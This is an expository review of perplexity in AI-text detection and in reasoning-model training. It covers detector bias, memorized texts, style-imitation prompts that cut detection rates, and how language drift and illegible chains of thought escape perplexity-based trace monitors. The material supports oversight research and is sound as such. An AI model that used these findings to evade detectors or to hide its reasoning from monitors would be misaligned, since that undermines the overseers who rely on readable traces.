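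Correcting grammar removes errors but leaves most of the vocabulary unchanged, whereas Liang and colleagues changed the vocabulary. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) argue that a limited vocabulary lowers perplexity and errors raise it, because a model gives low probability to the tokens of a misspelled word. They used a small Llama base model to measure log-perplexity (which they call entropy) on Czech essays and to rescore Liang and colleagues' English essays.

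| Essays | Second-language writers (nats) | Native writers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Czech, learners and schoolchildren | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech, advanced learners and 16- to 18-year-olds | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| English, TOEFL and eighth-graders | 2.50 | 2.99 |

In English, the second-language essays scored lower than native speakers' essays, so the original finding does not depend on GPT-2. In Czech they scored higher, though the difference was not significant among advanced writers, where each group had only 29 essays. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that Czech's complex word forms give learners more opportunities for error. The advanced learners scored well below the less advanced ones, so better Czech brought people's scores closer to those of machine text.

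Correcting the errors in the EssayForum essays did not push their scores towards the machine side, so the baseline is a more likely reason for Binoculars' success than the errors. Plain vocabulary makes every next word easier to predict, which lowers the baseline along with the perplexity. Liang and colleagues had recommended that detectors move beyond raw perplexity to comparisons of the kind DetectGPT makes. But the evidence for the baseline explanation is indirect. Hans and colleagues did not run Binoculars on the TOEFL essays, and their test included no native writers. It found a very low rate of false accusations on one website's essays, but it can't show whether the rate would have been even lower for native writers.

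A conventional genre, like a small vocabulary, can lower the score of human writing. In the Czech study, human texts from a national corpus of news, non-fiction and fiction averaged 3.30 nats, and GPT-4o's versions of them averaged 2.14. Thesis abstracts that students submitted in 2020 and 2021 averaged 2.34. If the abstracts' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the two corpus averages would wrongly flag about 85% of them as machine-written. Human Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40, and Al Ali and colleagues say a likely cause is that the scoring model had trained on Wikipedia.

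### Memorized texts

A model that has seen a text many times in training may be able to continue it word for word. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, give the Declaration of Independence as an example of a human document on which perplexity-based detectors fail. Hans and colleagues examined the problem with 11 famous texts. Binoculars put three of them below its threshold of 0.901, on the machine side. These are six of the 11, with the scores under the Falcon models:

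| Text | Log-perplexity (nats) | Baseline (nats) | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Machine |
| Passage from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | Human |

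The last text is an unreleased Bob Dylan song with a perplexity of about 27. His famous "Blowin' in the Wind" has a perplexity of about 3, so it would look machine-made on perplexity alone. Dividing by the baseline gives it a ratio of 0.917, just above the 0.901 threshold for human text. Hans and colleagues describe both songs as confidently human, which seems too strong for the famous one.

The baseline corrects for texts that are easy to predict, but it doesn't correct fully for memorized ones. Suppose the same model computes both the perplexity and the baseline. At one position in a memorized passage, it gives the correct next token a probability of 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over 1,000 tokens. The correct token has a surprisal of 0.05 nats. A token sampled from the same predictions has an average surprisal of 0.54 nats, because one sample in 20 is an improbable token with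 a surprisal of 9.9 nats. The memorized text never contains these improbable tokens, so each such position adds about ten times as much to the baseline as to the perplexity, which lowers the ratio.

Memorization probably doesn't explain every case. The passage from *Cosmos* has a perplexity of about 11, far too high for a text the model could recite. Its words were still easier for the model to predict than the model's own samples would have been on average, so Carl Sagan's prose may resemble what Falcon tends to write. The model may also have memorized parts of the passage, and the two averages can't distinguish these explanations. Fame doesn't guarantee a low score, since the opening chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* scored almost exactly like ordinary human writing.

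Hans and colleagues say the Constitution's score is consistent with what their detector measures, which is how likely a similar language model is to generate the text. People wrote the Constitution, but a language model is also quite likely to produce it. They note that the label could help someone looking for plagiarism but hurt someone removing machine text from a training collection. Three out of 11 is weak evidence of how often this happens, since the sample is small and the texts were chosen because models were likely to have memorized them.

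### Random tokens

Hans and colleagues also checked whether typos, computer-generated codes and other random-looking strings would be falsely flagged as machine-written. They used Binoculars to score random sequences of tokens from Falcon's vocabulary. These sequences had an average ratio of about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human text. The detector therefore labeled the noise human, with an average score about four and a half times as far above the threshold as that of ordinary human writing.

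This is a good result for a tool meant to avoid false accusations. It is also expected, because a trained model is extremely unlikely to generate a random sequence, even less likely than it is to generate a perfect piece of human prose by chance. But "human" on this scale only means "unlike the model", and the score has no separate region for text that neither a person nor a model would write.

The same problem appears in Tian's early explanation of GPTZero, *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*. His example is the sentence "Hi there, I am an AI", which a model would most likely continue with "assistant". If the next word is "potato" instead, Tian considers it more likely that a human wrote the sentence. He also says that a text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not to have been written by a human.

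Whether high perplexity suggests a human author depends on what could have produced the text. Among student essays, almost any text a model would not write comes from a person, because students don't submit random tokens. If the collection also contains garbled output, as a set of reasoning traces may, a high score could result from either human writing or garbling, so it no longer favors a human author.

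### Machine text in a borrowed style

A model can also write high-perplexity text if someone asks for it. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 American college admission essays, then gave each one back with the instruction "Elevate the provided text by employing literary language". The highest detection rate among the seven detectors fell from 100% to 13%, and the essays' perplexity rose sharply. In a similar test on scientific abstracts, asking for advanced technical language cut the highest rate from 68% to 28%. Hans and colleagues had asked for text in the voice of Carl Sagan or a pirate, which barely affected Binoculars. The two studies used different models, texts and detectors, so the baseline may explain only part of the difference.

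Those experiments used models from 2023. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization, tested how well current detectors handle imitations of named authors. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by each author and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject the model chose. Each model then wrote a plain text on the same topic from a prompt of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This gave 297 imitations and 297 plain texts.

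| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI, out of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plain AI texts missed, out of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, out of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Scientific imitations missed, out of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The detectors missed about 13% of the imitations on average and almost none of the plain texts. Most of the misses were in science. Pangram failed to flag 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only one of the 99 imitations of fiction. One possible reason is that scientific prose follows strict conventions, so a competent imitation shows few signs of the model that wrote it, but Epoch AI did not test this.

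Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's error rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. The test covers only one way of evading detection, at one length. Epoch AI didn't measure perplexity, so the results don't show whether the imitations that escaped detection were less predictable than those caught. The detectors it tested also no longer work by measuring perplexity.

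### Detectors that no longer use perplexity

The first version of GPTZero, released in January 2023, combined perplexity with burstiness, the variation in perplexity across a document. The company dropped both in autumn 2023, when it moved to a deep-learning system, according to a notice Tian later added to his explanation and GPTZero's help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, last updated in July 2026. Epoch AI's description of GPTZero as a detector that relies on perplexity and burstiness is therefore out of date.

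*GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system as a classifier trained on labeled examples of human, AI and mixed text. Pangram also uses a trained classifier. To train it, Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human documents and had language models write a counterpart to each document they selected, on the same topic and at the same length. After each round of training, they added human documents that the classifier still wrongly flagged, along with new counterparts, and trained it again. Epoch AI describes Originality.ai as a classifier trained on a large labeled collection.

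The detectors that still depend on predictability are mainly research tools such as Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and DetectGPT. Tian's older text also lists ZeroGPT and Copyleaks as commercial products built on perplexity, but it predates GPTZero's change and may be out of date. Liang and colleagues tested GPTZero in March 2023, before the change, and Hans and colleagues tested it in September 2023, around the time of the change, so neither result measures the current product.

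The best current detectors are trained classifiers, so their accuracy is not evidence that perplexity distinguishes machine-written text from human prose. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), by two economists with no declared financial interest in the companies, tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source classifier on 1,992 passages in six genres. Pangram almost never mislabelled human or machine-written text. The open-source tool is also a trained classifier, but it did so badly that the economists consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, so training alone does not make a detector accurate.

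Adam and colleagues found that open-source detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, did very poorly on scientific abstracts, paper reviews and product reviews by 2025 models. They attribute this to the age of the scoring models, since these methods work best when the scoring model closely resembles the one that wrote the text. They work for a competitor and chose the test, but their explanation fits DetectGPT's weaker results when the scoring model was not the one that wrote the text.

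Trained classifiers can be unfair to second-language writers too. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays and about five of another 5,600 essays by Asian students of English. These are Pangram's own figures, and its training pool included 165,000 second-language texts. Al Ali and colleagues tried the same TOEFL essays on Plagramme, another commercial detector, which wrongly flagged 23.1% of them and none of the eighth-graders' essays. Its verdicts had almost no correlation with the essays' perplexity, so low perplexity apparently did not cause these errors. On Czech essays, its error rates for learners and native writers were not significantly different.

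A classifier may also learn features that have nothing to do with authorship. Al Ali and colleagues trained one on Czech text, and it wrongly flagged 47.6% of the learners' essays but only 28.4% of the native schoolchildren's. This apparent bias came from non-breaking spaces in the children's files, a formatting character absent from the training data. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, accuracy on the children's essays fell from 71.6% to 42.4%, below the accuracy for the learners.

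Perplexity still has a small role in GPTZero's training. To make the classifier harder to fool, Adam and colleagues attack it with altered texts, replacing the words that most affect its classification. They allow a replacement only if it does not raise the text's perplexity much, which is a rough check that a fluent text has stayed fluent.

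## How perplexity moves when models are trained to reason

Detection experiments compare text from finished systems, but when a model is being trained to reason, the model writing the text changes from one checkpoint to the next while the scoring model stays the same. Two studies seem to disagree about the effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that traces become more predictable to the starting model during outcome-based reinforcement learning, which a perplexity monitor would register as a move towards ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller argue that the same kind of training can move a model's language arbitrarily far from human language. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differ in which model writes the text and which one scores it.

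### Lower perplexity under the starting model

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt each problem several times (here eight) and reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average. Training ran for 500 steps. To track perplexity, they drew 16 traces for each test problem and computed

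$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\mu}(\pi, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a problem from the set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a solution of $|y|$ tokens written by the model $\mu$, and $\pi$ is the model that scores $y$. The formula gives two curves, depending on which model writes the solutions and which scores them.

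As training went on, perplexity fell when the starting model scored each checkpoint's solutions, but rose when each checkpoint scored the starting model's solutions. It rose even for the starting model's correct solutions, which were less probable under the trained model than that model's solutions overall, so training did more than remove mistakes.

The fall in the first curve must come from a loss of entropy. Before training, the writer and the scorer are the same model, so the KL divergence between them is zero and the log-perplexity equals the entropy. The divergence cannot go below zero, so the entropy must fall by at least as much as the log-perplexity does. This is exact only for free samples. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated at a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus cut-off of 0.95, which lowers perplexity at every checkpoint but would not by itself produce a downward trend.

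*SAGE* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base to score 64 answers per model to each of two geometry problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Variants of GRPO that encourage exploration produced more answers with very high perplexity than standard reinforcement learning did. The paper counts this as a success, on the hypothesis that new ways of solving a problem show up as high-perplexity outliers. The same outliers could also be read as a sign of language drift.

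### Why reinforcement favors solutions that are already likely

Nguyen and colleagues trace the narrowing to on-policy sampling, which means that the model learns only from solutions it has just written itself. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the contribution of a solution $y$ to the expected update is

$$A(y)\,\pi(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$$

where $A(y)$ is the solution's reward relative to the average. The factor $\pi(y)$ makes the contribution proportional to the probability of the solution. A correct solution that the model hardly ever writes will seldom be among the eight attempts, and if all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

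Suppose a model has two correct ways to solve a problem, which it uses with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and it gives a wrong solution with probability 0.1. Each solution has its own adjustable weight, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training follows the expected update in very small steps. By the time the wrong solution's probability has dropped to 0.01, the correct solutions have probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.20. Although both received the same reward, the odds between them went from 2:1 to about 4:1, and the rarer one lost a third of its probability.

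Nguyen and colleagues saw the same tendency in a simulated choice among 50 actions, two of them correct. Reinforcement favored whichever correct action was more probable at the start, while supervised training on both made them equally probable. They also found that penalizing a wrong answer tends to raise the probability of the most likely alternative, whether or not it is correct.

A further effect connects different problems, because one set of parameters produces all the solutions. If training on solution $y$ to problem $x$ takes a step of size $\eta$, the log probability of solution $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

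$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

The product of the two gradients measures how similar the problems are for the model. In practice, training on some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to others, which the researchers call negative interference. Most of the learning signal came from problems the model could already solve, and correct solutions to the rest became less likely.

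Training with GRPO can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, it raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the model's chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Success with many attempts fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks.

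Before training, the Qwen models wrote some solutions as computer code and others in prose. Training moved them almost entirely to prose, which had been more accurate on three of the benchmarks, although code had been more accurate on Minerva. A reader might well find the later traces easier to follow. This kind of narrowing reduces variety but doesn't necessarily damage the language.

To test their explanation, Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's greedy answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the starting model's solutions. After this training, the 7B model solved 71.7% of Minerva problems within 256 attempts, and its single-attempt accuracy was slightly better than under GRPO. The result supports the explanation, but it reflects both changes together.

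### The two directions of KL divergence

Under a frozen reference model, the log-perplexity of a trained model's traces is the trained model's entropy plus $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained model}\,\|\,\text{reference})$. The drift that Sullivan and Koller define takes the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

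where $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of traces and answers in human language. Drift therefore rises when the model stops giving probability to things that people would write, even if its own output stays predictable to the reference model.

The three-word language shows how differently perplexity and drift can change. The scorer's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the ordinary human's were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose training collapses the scorer's distribution to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, while a frozen copy of the original remains as the reference.

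| Measure | Writer | Scorer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference perplexity | Trained model | Frozen copy | 2.45 | 1.71 |
| Perplexity of the original model's text | Frozen copy | Trained model | 2.45 | 6.39 |
| Drift, in nats | Human | Trained model | 0.05 | 1.28 |

The reference log-perplexity falls from 0.90 to 0.54 nats because entropy drops by 0.79 while divergence from the frozen copy rises by only 0.42 (figures rounded). Drift from the human source grows about 27-fold, but a monitor that checked only for rising reference perplexity would not detect it.

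The first two rows of the table reproduce the pattern in the two curves that Nguyen and colleagues measured. Their second curve is close to a drift measurement with the starting model in place of human language. The starting model's solutions are fixed, so their entropy is constant, and any rise in their average surprisal under later checkpoints must be a rise in $\mathrm{KL}(\text{starting model}\,\|\,\text{trained model})$. Sullivan and Koller point out that other researchers use this divergence to measure forgetting, and they describe drift as how much a model has forgotten about writing like a human. The two papers agree on this point. Training can make a model's traces more typical of its starting point while making the model worse at predicting what it used to write.

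The direction of the KL divergence also matters for the penalty meant to keep a model near its starting point. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained model}\,\|\,\text{starting model})$, stays small when the trained model abandons a kind of text, because it is averaged over the text the trained model writes. In the table's example, that penalty is 0.42 nats, while the divergence in the other direction is 0.96. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the usual penalty does not prevent narrowing, and their own alternative uses the other direction. They turned the penalty off in their GRPO runs, following earlier research that reported better results without it. The proofs by Sullivan and Koller also leave out the penalty, as some labs do in training.

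A model does not necessarily give its own traces the lowest perplexity. Text from another source can score lower if its entropy is low enough, as the formulaic human writer's did in the three-word language. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), seven models scored traces from several models on the same programming problems. Five of the seven reportedly gave their own traces higher average perplexity than other models' traces, although differences in how providers ran the models may have affected the scores.

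### How far the drift theorems reach

Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about drift. They assume a finite vocabulary, a maximum length for prompts, traces and answers, and a nonzero probability for every possible text under human language and every model. They also assume that, for each prompt, the answer key does not give all answers the same probability. They define a reinforcement learning run as any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls, and a supervised fine-tuning run as any sequence in which the loss on the training data never rises. These definitions do not require that an actual training algorithm could get from one model to the next.

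The proof that outcome reward allows unlimited drift uses an artificial model that responds to every prompt with the trace least probable in human language, followed by the best answer. Mixing this model into the starting model in steadily increasing proportion gives a sequence of models whose reward never falls. Along the sequence, human traces become ever less probable and the drift grows towards infinity.

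Drift grows slowly, though. If the starting model still accounts for 1% of the mixture, no text has become more than 100 times less probable than it was at the start, so drift has risen by at most $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, for the whole trace. For a 200-token trace, that is about 0.02 nats per token. By then, 99% of the model's traces are as unlike human language as possible, and their reference perplexity would be enormous. Drift, as defined, is therefore a weak sign of gibberish as long as the model still writes normally now and then.

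The limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning is finite but can be extremely large. It grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. If that ratio is 2 for each token, then over 200 tokens it is $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, and the limit in nats is at least about that size. The contrast between the two kinds of training holds mathematically, but it gives no usable guarantee for an actual fine-tuned model.

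The remaining theorem states that raising any cap on drift strictly increases the maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot keep traces monitorable without some loss of performance. But the proof depends on answers and works even if the wording of the traces never changes. The best possible model always gives the most likely answer. Human language gives every wrong answer some probability, so a model that is never wrong has infinite drift.

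A model may be able to approach that limit with little loss of reward. Suppose that people answer correctly 90% of the time, whatever trace they write, and that a model writes exactly the same traces but answers correctly 99.9% of the time. Its drift is 0.37 nats. If it made one error in a million answers, its drift would still be only 1.06 nats. A modest cap on drift would therefore reduce this model's reward very little. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not shown how steeply reward falls as the cap tightens, and they have not tested this theorem experimentally.

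One reply to the objection that only the answers change is that typical human traces lead to wrong answers on problems people usually get wrong. A model that wrote such traces and then gave the right answers would have to be using the words in a different sense. That is a fair point about a model that keeps the typical traces, but a model can also learn to write the correct traces that people produce only occasionally. If 10% of human traces are correct, and a model writes correct ones 99% of the time, each in its usual human wording, the drift is 3.8 nats, not far below the 4.6 nats for the mixture that writes unreadable traces 99% of the time. Since drift can be almost equal for a model that reasons clearly and one that writes mostly gibberish, a theorem about capping drift cannot settle whether readable traces reduce performance.

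Sullivan and Koller cite more direct evidence from training, DeepSeek's finding that a penalty for mixing languages made R1-Zero's traces more readable but reduced its performance. Because this result comes from one penalty on one model, it is weak evidence for a general trade-off between readability and performance. Sullivan and Koller also note that switching between languages may not be drift in their sense.

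### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The theorems don't establish when drift happens in practice. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that it is a side effect of learning something new. If a model can already solve a kind of problem some of the time, reinforcement learning only has to make its existing behavior more frequent, and its language should stay much the same. If the model cannot solve the problem, training has to find new behavior, and with no pressure on the wording, that behavior may include new ways of writing.

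They tested the idea on the school arithmetic collection GSM8K, using small base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model went through reinforcement learning five times and supervised fine-tuning five times, with different random seeds. To judge how familiar the task was, they counted how often each model's first or last answer was correct before this training, because the models kept generating text after answering. Qwen's was correct 61% of the time, and most of what it still had to learn was when to stop.

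As a stand-in for drift, they measured how well other models could follow the traces. They cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and asked three small instruction-tuned models to predict the final answer from each partial trace, without showing them the question. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the writer's final answer, even if that answer was wrong. They then repeated the test with readers from the same family, given the same kind of training with different seeds. The last two columns below summarize the difference between the two kinds of training across all the cut-off points. A negative number means traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

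| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Difference for outside readers | Difference for sibling readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The results fit the hypothesis. The two models for which the task was new wrote traces that were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, while Qwen's were about equally easy to follow after either. Checkpoints with similar accuracy showed the same pattern. Sibling runs of Llama and Gemma also followed each other's traces less well after reinforcement learning, and Sullivan and Koller infer that each run had changed in a different way. If so, a model with the same training as the one it monitors may still follow its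 traces poorly.

Several features of the design weaken these conclusions. Novelty varied only between model families, so anything else that distinguishes Qwen from Llama and Gemma could explain the difference. The study also compared two trained models without measuring how legible their traces were before training. Supervised fine-tuning used solutions written in one clear style, so it may have improved legibility while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. The sibling runs have the same problem, because five models trained to imitate the same solutions should follow each other's traces easily. Finally, a reader may fail to predict an answer because the arithmetic makes no sense, even if every sentence is plain English. This could matter for the Gemma models, which still got most problems wrong.

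The sample traces are mildly odd. One problem asks how much a groomer charges for a dog after a 30% discount on a $100 fee. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model writes that "The total cost of the dog is $100" and correctly answers $70. It mislabels the price of the grooming as the price of the dog, but its reasoning is easy to follow. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of their models' traces became as illegible as some from frontier models.

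They did not compute reference perplexity for these runs, and it may well have fallen. Many sentences in the Llama traces follow the same pattern, such as "The number of customers who bought 1 DVD each is 3", and repeat words from the question. Such repetition usually makes text easier to predict. If perplexity did fall, the same training could count as drift by their test but as a move towards the reference model by the perplexity test.

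Their hypothesis also helps explain the falling curve that Nguyen and colleagues reported. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 60% of the MATH500 problems on a single attempt, so training had plenty of existing behavior to strengthen. Neither paper tracks perplexity during long training on problems that the starting model almost never solves, which is the case most relevant to a monitor. There, new behavior might raise the score at first, and later narrowing might lower it again, unless the model had settled into a private code.

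### Perplexity of the answer instead of the trace

Another line of research reports perplexity before and after reinforcement learning but means something different by it. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, measured how well a model predicts the reference answer after writing its own trace. The trained model does the scoring, and the trace itself does not count. The researchers wanted a reward for questions that no program can check, such as requests for a proof. In place of a 1 or a 0, the model can receive the log probability that it gives to the reference answer $a^*$ after prompt $p$ and trace $z$:

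$$R = \log \pi(a^* \mid p, z)$$

They compared this with ordinary outcome reward, a reward equal to the probability itself, and supervised fine-tuning on answers without traces. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen with 3 billion parameters. The accuracies below are for two of the four combinations of model and mathematics dataset, using greedy decoding.

| Training | Llama on MATH: accuracy | Llama on MATH: answer perplexity | Qwen on DeepScaleR: accuracy | Qwen on DeepScaleR: answer perplexity |
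|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 67.3 | 14.0% | 13.1 |
| Outcome reward | 42.7% | 13.9 | 38.3% | 34.9 |
| Probability reward | 44.2% | 7.1 | 38.7% | 15.3 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3% | 2.2 | 37.9% | 1.8 |
| Supervised, no trace | 14.4% | 2.6 | 11.5% | 2.1 |

All three rewards gave similar accuracy, but the answer perplexities differed by a factor of up to 19. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, outcome reward nearly tripled accuracy but left answer perplexity much higher than before training, which shows that a model can become more accurate while getting worse at predicting the right answers.

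Suppose each answer is a single token. One model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999 on eight questions out of ten and 0.0001 on the other two. Its expected accuracy is 80% and its perplexity is 6.3. A more cautious model gives the correct answer 0.9 on the same eight questions and 0.05 on the other two, for an expected accuracy of 73% and a perplexity of 2.0. Outcome reward favors the first model, because the difference between 0.0001 and 0.05 on a missed question hardly affects the average reward. Under a log-probability reward, the same difference changes the reward for that question by 6.2 nats. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the same explanation for their results. The more cautious model is less accurate when answers are sampled freely. At a temperature of 1, the Llama model trained with the log-probability reward was right on 34.7% of MATH problems, against 41.4% with outcome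 reward.

Here the trained model assigns probabilities to reference answers from a dataset, so this perplexity is computed in the same direction as drift. It covers only the answers, and it did not always get worse under outcome reward. In both Llama experiments it improved a great deal from a very poor starting value. These results are therefore not evidence for or against a fall in the reference perplexity of traces.

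When Qwen trained with the log-probability reward on proofs, which have no checkable answer, its traces unexpectedly shrank from an average of 226 tokens to about 5, including the formatting around them. Its perplexity on the reference proofs fell from 3.27 to 2.77, the same as after supervised fine-tuning with no trace. At the start of training, longer traces tended to go with a lower probability for the reference answer, so the reward favored shorter ones. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the traces longer by penalizing short ones or by strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the models then predicted the reference proofs less well.

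## Whether a low score means a readable trace

Training a model to reason can raise or lower the perplexity of its traces, and monitoring those traces requires knowing which scores go with text that people can follow. An agreed example of a natural reasoning trace would provide a baseline, but human reasoning reads very differently when it is spoken aloud, worked out on scratch paper or written up as a finished solution.

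### What a natural trace would be

The closest human counterpart to a reasoning trace is a recording of someone thinking aloud. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, collected 1,346 transcripts from 236 people, with a median length of 326 words. The participants talked through problems from a set of 30 that needed no special knowledge, and software transcribed the recordings. Fifteen language models each wrote one trace per problem, with a median length of 475 words.

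In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer messages but is attentive in person. One participant, in an answer of 285 words, said "what i think is happening is that there's a mismatch in communication styles", and the transcript has no capital letters or punctuation at that point. Olmo-3-7B reached the same diagnosis in 744 words, after stating its goal and going through the situation step by step. Li and colleagues note that people thinking aloud leave out steps they have practiced often, so even a faithful transcript is incomplete.

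The study labeled each transcript for 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification and backtracking, but did not measure how predictable the transcripts are. A base model would probably give the transcripts higher perplexity than the models' traces, because missing punctuation, transcription errors and false starts raise surprisal. But plain spoken vocabulary would lower it, as limited vocabulary did in the TOEFL essays, so the direction of the difference is a guess. Since people and models worked on the same problems, researchers could score both sets with the problem in the scorer's context. They could then restore the transcripts' punctuation and score them again to see how much of any gap came from the missing punctuation.

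Written human solutions often present their steps in a different order from model traces. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked experienced competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems, explain their thinking in great detail and avoid copying the style of reasoning models. The volunteers usually wrote their solutions after solving the problem, and often stated a conclusion before the steps that supported it. Model traces tended to present steps in the order the model found them. For example, a model might find that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that another pair is equal, and only afterward conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

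Du and colleagues revised the human solutions three times. They added marked phases such as a failed first attempt, then simplified special cases, and finally put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt was between 3.9% and 5.5%, compared with 19.3% after training on 50 traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Fifty QwQ traces that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, at 21.2%. As training data, the volunteers' attempts to write down their full reasoning were therefore very different from a model's traces. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' varied writing styles made their solutions harder to learn from.

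A base model's training data probably contains far more finished solutions than transcripts of people thinking, so a tidy write-up is likely to score lower perplexity than a record full of false starts. If training led a reasoning model to write tidy solutions instead of showing its exploration, perplexity would probably fall, and a monitor would register this as a move towards ordinary language. Readers might prefer the new traces, but they would learn less about how the model reached its answers.

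People's speech also shows when their reasoning is failing. Li and colleagues rated the logical coherence of each trace from 0 to 2, adjusting for length. Human transcripts averaged 1.81 when the answer was correct and 1.02 when it was wrong, while the difference for the models was only 0.18. People who got a problem wrong also talked more about their own limits, saying things like "I am not good at this type of problems." Li and colleagues suggest that models may write locally consistent text by default, which hides failure from readers. GPT-4.1 both labeled the traces and judged the answers, so the result depends on its judgment of coherence. Low perplexity mostly reflects smooth text, which is weak evidence that a model's reasoning is sound if this result is right.

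### Traces that became illegible

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tests what happens when traces become unreadable, using 14 models and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ten of the models were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The four that weren't Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further with reinforcement learning to make R1 and R1-Zero, almost never did, so that training is the likely cause.

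Jose split each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had a language model grade every chunk, with higher grades for less legible text. One question was how many products form when a labeled bromobenzene reacts with sodium amide. R1 began by restating the question in plain English, in a passage graded 1. A later passage, graded 5, includes the words "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". A chemist could probably guess that "benz Sibelius" stands for benzyne, a molecule that forms during the reaction. Close to the answer, in a passage graded 8, R1 wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Across the traces, openings were usually very legible, and later chunks were much more likely to be illegible.

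To test whether QwQ needed the illegible text, Jose cut off its traces where chunks began to receive grades of 6 or more, then made the model answer immediately. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports a 53% fall in accuracy, while his post about the paper reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers. The two figures agree if the first is relative and the second is in percentage points, which would mean that accuracy fell from about 68% to about 32%.

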